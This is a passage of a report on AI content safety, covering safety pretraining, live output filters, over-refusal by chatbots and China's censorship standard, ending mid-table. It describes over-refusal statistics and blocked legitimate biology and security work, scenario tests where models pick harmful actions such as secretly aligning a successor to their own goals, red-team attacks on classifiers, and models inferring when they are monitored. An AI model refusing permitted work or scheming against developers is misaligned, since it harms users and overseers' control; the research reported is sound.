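The researchers tested the procedure on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After this training, nearly all attacks failed against every model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and attacked them again.

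| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| Labels added as well | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to attack than training on the unfiltered corpus. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it, but they did not test this separately. They added the other methods in a fixed order, so the table cannot show what refusals or labels would have achieved on their own. The refusal dialogues closely resemble the behaviour in the test, so some of the improvement may come from practising it earlier and more often. The timing of labels seems to matter. When the researchers introduced them only during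 later training, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded.

Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance on standard benchmarks. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave identical post-training to the released model and to SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size. The safety-pretrained model again kept most of its resistance to attack after mathematics training, but it scored much lower than SmolLM2 on general tests, averaging 27.4 percent on three of them. The safety data may not explain the whole gap, because Maini and colleagues had compared their model with one they trained themselves, not with the released SmolLM2.

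Shang and colleagues then used the safety-pretrained model as a teacher. SmolLM2 wrote its own answers to safety prompts, and the teacher corrected its predictions token by token. After this training, SmolLM2 averaged 48.2 percent on the general tests. Training it on mathematics then raised the rate of successful attacks by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model that had received only the usual safety post-training. A developer might therefore do safety pretraining once, on a small model, and pass on much of the benefit to other models.

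### Writing about AI that misbehaves

Web crawls contain science fiction about computers that turn on their makers and technical papers about models that deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this material will learn to predict that AI assistants misbehave, and so will misbehave when it acts as one. One proposed remedy is to remove such writing from the training data.

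*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was an unfiltered model based on the one from *Deep Ignorance*. For the second, the researchers used a blacklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. They replaced the removed text, 9.3 percent of the main corpus, by repeating other text. The third and fourth models were trained on all the original text plus extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The system chooses badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

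The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The extra documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action.

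| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the unfiltered model had only a slight overall preference for the good action. Filtering strengthened that preference, but the blacklist had removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the unfavourable. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that stories of bad AI had made the unfiltered model behave worse. Adding such stories tests this more directly, and doing so made the model only 6 points worse on the article scenarios and no worse on the others.

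Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, even though all the stories of bad AI were still in the corpus. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI system considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such decisions. Combining the filter with the good examples worked about as well as using the good examples alone.

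The difference persisted after post-training. Even when a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model picked the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. After post-training, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that exposure to bad text can make later correction easier.

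Good examples are also easier to use than a filter, because a developer can add them to an existing model. Without the special prompt, models that received them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining picked the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent for models that received them throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 percent to 48 percent with filtering, 47 percent with late examples, and 45 percent with examples throughout.

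These experiments measure which of two described actions a small model selects, not what a stronger model would do during a long task with real tools. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and they left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use in post-training. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

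### When to delete, rewrite or label

Removing bad examples works best when the bad output depends on specific content that the model cannot assemble from other material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then tested it mostly on prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. The share of unsafe output was 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe, and still 16.6 percent when none were. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered it only to 13.6 percent, probably because the generator can combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the output was unsafe whatever the training data.

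Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a generator can produce only if it has seen examples. For hateful images and self-harm, the researchers found no significant relationship with the share of unsafe training images. Fine-tuning the model trained on the cleanest collection partly undid the benefit of filtering, even though all four classifiers considered the new images safe. Its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3 percent, but it remained safer than the other models after the same fine-tuning.

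The evidence on text supports the same conclusion. A model that has never read the many facts of virology cannot easily work them out. But it needs no special facts to be deceitful or cruel, so a developer who wants to prevent such behavior has to influence what the model does with ordinary language. Deleting bad examples does this poorly and can remove examples that later training would have used. Deletion is still the obvious choice for material that is illegal to hold.

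Rewriting makes most sense for pages that mix harmful content with information worth keeping, such as the history of lynching. It requires far more computation than deletion because a language model has to write every replacement. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens this way. Labelling keeps the original wording and lets the developer control the model's output as it writes. But someone who downloads the model can switch off the search procedure that avoids the label, and could in principle reverse it to favour the kind of text the label marks.

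Tice and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding examples of good conduct, putting existing accounts of misbehaviour into context, and deleting only the most harmful documents. Their candidates for deletion include detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

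## How do filters on questions and answers work, and how often do they stop the wrong thing?

Training cannot make a model behave well every time, so companies that run chatbots also filter what users send and what the model answers. When a filter wrongly stops a coding assistant halfway through a job, the programmer notices at once.

### Four ways to stop an answer

The simplest live filter compares the user's message with a list of words before the model receives it. A computer can check thousands of entries in less time than the model needs to write one word, so the user notices no delay. If a match blocks the message, the operator also saves the cost of generating an answer. But because the filter runs before the model answers, it can check only the user's message.

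The second method forbids certain tokens while the model writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, which the program converts into a probability:

P(token i) = e^(z_i) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

The program then picks the next token according to these probabilities. To forbid a token, the operator lowers its score until its probability is practically zero, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise correspondingly. This takes one extra calculation per step and causes no noticeable delay.

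Many words are hard to ban because they consist of several tokens. Suppose an operator wants to ban "arsenic", and the vocabulary splits it into "ars" and "enic". Banning "ars" may also block "arson", and banning "enic" may block "scenic". The program could forbid "enic" only when it follows "ars", but by then the model has written "ars" and has to finish the word some other way, perhaps as "arsenal". The word may also split differently if it is capitalized or follows a space, so the ban has to cover every version. Even then, the model can describe the poison without naming it.

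In the third method, a classifier checks the answer as it streams onto the screen. If a model writes 60 tokens a second and the operator holds back the latest 30 until the classifier has checked them, the user waits an extra half-second. However, the classifier has to classify unfinished text, and if it stops the answer, the user is left with a fragment.

The last method checks the complete answer and, if necessary, replaces it with an apology or a safer version. This gives the filter the most evidence, but the user in this example would wait ten seconds for the first word. An operator can avoid the wait by displaying the answer before the check finishes, but then text may vanish while someone is reading it, as happens with some Chinese chatbots.

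### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 words

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. *Banned*, a New York University article on work by the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, describes a list of 1,170 words in Copilot. Copilot did not respond to text containing any of these words, or display suggestions containing them. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

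GitHub stored the list as hashes. A hash function turns each word into a code that nobody can directly reverse. The program hashes what the user types and checks whether the result is on the list. Hashing hides the entries from a casual reader, but it doesn't keep them secret for long, because anyone can hash a dictionary and see which words match.

Dolan-Gavitt called the method "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought that some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users from offensive text. The political words on the list support this reading. Few people are offended by the word "liberal", but a company may worry about what its product would write alongside it, and a list is an easy way to block that text.

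In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where a customer's age and gender are ordinary entries in a database. The user who reported the problem called it a bug because GitHub had not documented it, and guessed that the company was worried about what a model trained on biased data might suggest. If so, GitHub could have withheld only the offensive suggestions. Copilot withheld harmless ones too because it reacted to the word in the programmer's file.

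Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell filters that let business customers add their own word lists. A bank might list the code name of an unannounced merger, which no general classifier could recognise as confidential. A list is the right tool for a few unusual names, but the customer has to watch for false matches because the cloud company does not know what each entry is for.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

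In late 2024, users discovered that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Developers could still generate all six names through OpenAI's programming interface, so the filter was in the ChatGPT apps rather than in the models.

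According to an Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the filter is hard-coded and Hood's name was probably the first on it. ChatGPT had invented lurid stories about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court, according to Willison. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT falsely reported a sexual harassment claim against him. The chatbot had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, according to 404 Media.

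The reasons for the other entries are less clear. Mind Matters notes that Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority and that Zittrain, a law professor, has spoken about the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask for the removal of information about themselves. OpenAI told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, and ZME Science reports that the name worked again in less than a day. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but it did not explain the other entries. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusal to say five things* found that those names still stopped the chatbot after Mayer's was fixed.

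Blocking a list of names prevents the harm that Hood and Turley complained about, because a chatbot can hardly accuse a man of a crime if it cannot write his name. It is also much quicker than finding out why a model produces false stories about him. But the filter blocked the names in every context, so ChatGPT could not summarise Turley's articles or a news report that mentioned him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* criticises this as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats that harms everyone with a legitimate question.

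Names also rarely belong to only one person. Techdirt's best guess is that the block on "David Mayer" concerned an American theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a member of Islamic State who sometimes used the same name. If that is correct, the watch lists caused trouble for the historian, and a filter on the name then blocked mentions of everyone else called David Mayer.

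### Filters against copying

Some filters compare a model's output with existing texts instead of a list of forbidden words. They are meant to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted work or personal data it memorised in training. Before the model adds each token, such a filter can check whether that token would complete a passage on file and, if so, make the model choose another.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that prevented every exact copy of training text. Their model still leaked memorised information, in some cases even when they used the original prompts. The filter worked as designed, but they had defined copying too narrowly.

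Suppose a model has memorised the sentence "Anna Berg lives at 14 Mill Lane". An exact-match filter blocks that sentence but allows "Anna Berg's home is at 14 Mill Lane", which is just as harmful to her. Copyright raises the same problem, since changing a few words in a long poem does not make it a new one. A looser filter would catch these near copies, but also more text that merely resembles something on file. Many programs contain almost identical lines because there is only one sensible way to write them, and legal notices and recipes repeat stock phrases for similar reasons.

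A filter can tell the user about a match instead of blocking it. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a test version of Copilot that detects suggestions matching public code and lists the repositories (shared code collections) where the code appears, along with their licences. A programmer can then use the code and obey the licence, or write something else. Such a notice suits code with a known public source, but not a leaked home address, because pointing to the source would add to the harm.

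### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Most live filters for dangerous subjects now use classifiers. Anthropic has published details of two generations of its system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a "constitution", a set of rules that separate forbidden from permitted content. They then use a language model to generate example conversations and train the classifiers on them.

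In the first system, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer as the model generated it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

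Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned it in stages. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, because a sentence that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular request. This caught more attacks but took 50 percent more computation. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one examined only about a tenth of the traffic.

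The final version starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

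A probe that reacted to each token separately would stop many harmless answers, because a single word can set it off. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. The training labels also applied only to whole conversations, so an answer that begins with the history of chemistry and later turns to making a weapon is labeled "harmful" even though its opening is harmless. To keep the probe from learning to flag such openings, the researchers gave most weight in training to the places where it was most confident of harm.

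If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the conversation to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the systems, with costs relative to the older design, not to the cost of running Claude. The last column counts serious vulnerabilities per million attempts by people Anthropic invited to attack the system. A vulnerability was serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

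| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025. Most of that drop probably does not come from the new design, since the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073 percent. The clearest gain is in cost. If the older design still added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1 percent. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests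 than the separate classifiers did.

The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. The last column rests on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to chance. In about 1,700 hours, no attacker found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Theoretical work has shown that no filter outside the model can catch everything.

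### What a small error rate means at scale

If a chatbot receives 100 million harmless messages a day and its filter wrongly stops 0.1 percent of them, 100,000 messages get no proper answer that day. At 0.05 percent, it would still be 50,000. Anthropic's refusal rate is not quite a false-positive rate, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. But because harmful requests are rare, the same arithmetic that gives corpus filters low precision applies here.

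At a rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 20 messages a day gets a wrong refusal about every 50 days. Most people would put up with that. The rate matters more when an AI agent works through a long task on its own. If the task involves 500 checks, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.

Filters also make more of their errors on some users than on others. A microbiologist may be wrongly blocked every day, because almost everything in the job resembles the material the filter is meant to stop, while a teacher planning history lessons may never be blocked. An average error rate over all traffic doesn't show this difference, so researchers also test models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

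### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known tests for it. XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Its makers concluded that models refuse mainly because they react to single words. This is the Scunthorpe problem, even though the models have no word list. OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories.

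Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put these and other test questions to six models in August 2026. OR-Bench-Hard is a selection of 1,319 prompts that earlier models tended to refuse, and FalseReject is a newer collection of difficult but harmless prompts. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse. A refusal counted only if two judge models from other companies agreed on it. For Claude Opus 5, the table separates the model's own refusals from requests that Anthropic's classifier stopped.

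| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, classifier blocks | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
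| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest has become too easy for these models, so it can no longer distinguish between them. On the harder sets, the best models still refuse a noticeable share of prompts that the benchmarks' makers consider harmless, though some readers would disagree in individual cases. Because the makers chose these prompts for their difficulty, the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse harmless prompts in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models.

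For Opus 5, the separate classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the failures on OR-Bench-Hard. Across all 7,664 prompts, including harmful ones, the classifier stopped 794 requests and the model itself refused 790. Retraining the model to be more helpful would therefore have fixed only about half of the refusals. The other companies' classifiers intervened much less. They blocked 146 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the table leaves out, and 38 and 19 requests to the two Gemini models.

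A filter can stop harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash refused 95 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and only 7 percent of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, while Haiku 4.5 refused 98 percent of the harmful requests and 33 percent of the harmless ones. The StrongREJECT requests used here are plain, so these results do not measure how well a model resists someone who is trying to trick it, and extra caution may help in those cases.

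Even counting refusals requires more than a word list. Some earlier studies searched each answer for typical opening phrases, such as an apology. That method would have overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals, at 32.8 percent of all prompts against the judges' 20.9 percent, because the model often began like a refusal and then answered. It would have missed some of Opus 5's refusals, counting 7.0 percent instead of 11.5 percent, because that model tended to decline in a conversational tone.

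### Biologists and security engineers in 2026

The largest dispute about false positives so far concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable public model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

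Anthropic said its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, and that misuse could be catastrophic. It could either release the model with a crude filter or hold it back for weeks or months until it had a better one. Releasing it with the crude filter let people who wanted help with code or contracts start at once, but the filter also blocked some harmless questions about biology.

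Users were frustrated with the filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set it off and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Falling back to a weaker model is better than refusing when someone wants to understand a blood test, because the weaker model can usually explain it. The fallback is less useful to a researcher who chose Fable 5 for its ability in biology.

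In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. The company says this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. The remaining 15 percent could still be a large number because the launch filter had stopped nearly everything, though some of these fallbacks are intended. Anthropic still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and admits that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

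Computer security poses the same difficulty, because engineers often have to attack their own product to find out whether a flaw is real. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI models refusing to help with security questions, quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, as saying that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A flaw may be unreachable in practice, and engineers who cannot test for this do not know which repairs are urgent. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's security research group Talos, that restrictive models also hamper teams responding to an attack in progress, while the attackers work without such limits.

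Explaining one's authority to a model does not necessarily prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models on criminal law, where lawyers routinely have to discuss violence and drugs. The models refused more often when a request was presented as coming from a legal authority. The paper cites a separate study of cybersecurity in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals. The extra words may resemble those of suspicious requests.

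Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservative and would improve.

It did so again in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool will see about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the security filter. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Fewer interventions help users whatever the cause, but they don't necessarily mean the filter has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

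### Layers and expert access

Developers reply to such complaints that they can reduce both kinds of error by combining several filters, and by giving verified experts a less restricted model. Whether combining filters reduces both errors depends on how they are arranged. In Anthropic's newest classifier system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, but the system refuses only 0.05 percent. The second stage clears about 99 of every 100 conversations it receives, so a developer can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users.

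If each filter can refuse on its own, however, their mistakes add up. Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and the classifier blocked another 17.4 percent, so 23.6 percent would have gone without a proper answer. Adding a filter like this means accepting more false positives in return for catching more harmful requests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the model refused 59.7 percent and the classifier blocked a further 34.6 percent.

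Expert access can improve this trade-off because it adds information that the text of a request lacks, such as the user's identity and profession. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security workers and life scientists, and OpenAI has one called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's programme permits tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes, and has further levels of approval for riskier work.

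The programmes do not yet reach everyone with a good reason for access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users, it offered the model only to a set of US organisations. Security professionals also told InternetUA that verified users still got a full answer to a request one day and a refusal of the same request the next. Jordan found that when harmless prompts that a model had refused once were repeated, between 2 and 15 percent drew a mixture of answers and refusals, depending on the model. Other ways of counting gave higher figures.

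techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior engineer in Estonia, describes what this is like in practice. In November, the engineer asked Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product that he was working on. It found a flaw that needed one changed line, and the safeguards then interrupted the repair. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to submit an identity document, give up any special terms on data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. He objects that criminals do not apply for anything and simply use open-weight models with their refusals removed.

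One angry post doesn't show how often this happens, and identity checks make it harder to misuse the strongest models, which are not open. But law-abiding professionals can also switch to open-weight models. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions are driving them towards Chinese ones such as the GLM family, which they can run on their own computers without anyone's approval. Crowdfense, a company that deals in software vulnerabilities, already uses local systems to look for them, partly for secrecy, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and its finders would rather not describe it to another company's chatbot.

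## What lists does the Chinese state require, and how do chatbots there apply them?

Some security engineers now prefer Chinese models, but the companies that make them have filtering duties of their own. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must keep certain political content out of its answers. The state names the kinds of content and recommends how many keywords a company should have for each, but the company chooses the keywords.

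### The law and the standard

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes them as an extension of the country's existing censorship, which the state delegates to companies. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

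The technical details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation in May 2026. Some companies that have to follow the standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

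The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended and not binding by itself. But officials can use it when they register, test and evaluate AI services, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with its registration. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu, the regulator's teams focused heavily on politically sensitive questions when they audited models. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator announced that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

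In an overview of China's AI standards, CSET (2025) said it was unclear how closely companies follow the details, given their rush to develop new models. It also noted that China often delays publishing the full text of such standards for months.

### Thirty-one risks

The standard lists 31 risks, in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values": subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism and social instability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits.
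- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

Developers elsewhere also try to keep out obscenity, racial abuse and private data. The political entries differ because they protect the state. The standard doesn't define harm to the national image, so a cautious company may block any criticism of the government.

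According to the standard's introduction, generative AI has made work and daily life more convenient but has also brought many new cybersecurity risks, so it is "urgently necessary" to establish safety baselines. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. On this reasoning, a chatbot that encourages separatism poses the same kind of problem as one that spreads terrorist propaganda, because both endanger the public. CSET, however, concluded that a 2024 draft of the standard dealt with some real security concerns but was mainly meant to prevent content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power.

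### Sources, keywords and pass marks

A company has to sample each data source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, before collecting text from it. If more than 5 percent of the content contains any of the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. It has to check again after collection, with the same limit.

If a foreign newspaper has 10,000 articles online and 400 of them count as harming China's image, a Chinese company may collect from the site but must then filter out those 400. If 600 count as harmful in this way, the company must leave out the whole site, including the other 9,400 articles.

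The company also needs a keyword library with at least 10,000 entries, which it should update at least weekly. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. The standard contains no keywords. Keyword matching is one of the standard's methods for filtering training data and checking users' messages. Classifiers are another, and they should cover all 31 risks.

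An appendix describes how to test the results:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
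| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 percent mark applies to what the model writes before any further processing, so a company has to train the model to avoid the listed content and can't pass just by adding a strict output filter. But up to 100 of 1,000 sampled answers may still contain a listed risk, leaving many for live filters to catch.

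### Questions a model must refuse, and questions it must answer

For the last two tests, the company builds two banks of at least 500 questions each and updates the first bank at least once a month. The first bank contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each "core values" risk and each kind of discrimination. The second contains questions it must not refuse, with at least 20 for each subject. The subjects are China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

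If the company draws 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second. The second test stops a company from making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions Chinese history. However, the answers must also avoid the listed risks. A model that explains the political system must do so without harming the national image, and for some questions that may leave little except the official account.

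Companies write both question banks themselves, so they can leave out the difficult cases. A 95 percent pass rate on such questions is weak evidence of how the model handles a borderline case, such as a pupil asking what caused the famine under Mao Zedong.

### What changed from 2024

The new standard's predecessor was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It has the same 5 percent limit, keyword quotas, question banks and pass marks. It required a keyword library and question banks but only recommended their exact sizes. The new standard moves the library and question banks to an appendix "for reference".

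The new standard also leaves out a ban on training with any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read literally, that ban could have excluded Wikipedia and many foreign newspapers, a serious loss for a company trying to compete with American models. The standard also omits an instruction to check users' messages to guide the model towards "positive" content.

The 2024 document required companies to act against users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, for instance by suspending their access. Companies now set their own limit and announce it to users. The new standard adds rules for models that run on a user's own device. These models need a built-in module that checks answers with tools such as a keyword library, updates the library when the device is online, and keeps a log that the device can upload or export.

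### A ready-made list of 12,000 keywords

Alibaba Cloud offers a filter for training data with a built-in list of more than 12,000 sensitive keywords, so a company doesn't have to build its list from scratch. By comparison, the OpenDCAI tool described in the first section has 403 English entries. Alibaba's filter marks each text that contains a keyword and can record which one it found. By default, it drops every marked text. Customers can change this rule or supply their own keyword list.

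The list is just over the required minimum size, but this may be a coincidence, since Alibaba's description doesn't print the keywords or mention the national standard. Like the rule used for C4, the default ignores a text's length and purpose. If the name of a banned movement is on the list, the filter drops both the movement's leaflets and a government statement against it.

### Where five chatbots stop a conversation

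Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied how live services apply such filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. With the help of three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. In March 2025, they sent every query five times to Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, so they could read text that a server had sent but the screen did not show.

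All five services had input filters, which stopped some questions before the chatbot searched the web or wrote anything. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sent an explicit error code when this happened, but DeepSeek's users saw no warning, so they could not tell the block from an ordinary refusal.

Some services also blocked queries at the search stage. Baidu's chatbot sometimes stopped before delivering any search results, and Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi stopped other queries after the results had arrived but before the answer began. DeepSeek searched the web for only about 15 percent of the queries that had passed its input filter. It let through 22 percent of those it searched for, compared with 88 percent of the rest. The web pages may have introduced content that its filter rejects, but DeepSeek may also have searched mainly for questions that were already sensitive.

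Finally, all five services had output filters that acted after the answer had begun. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes displayed part of an answer, then replaced it with an error message. Baidu's server sent complete answers, but the browser displayed only a fragment, in some cases just a word or two.

The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

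| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
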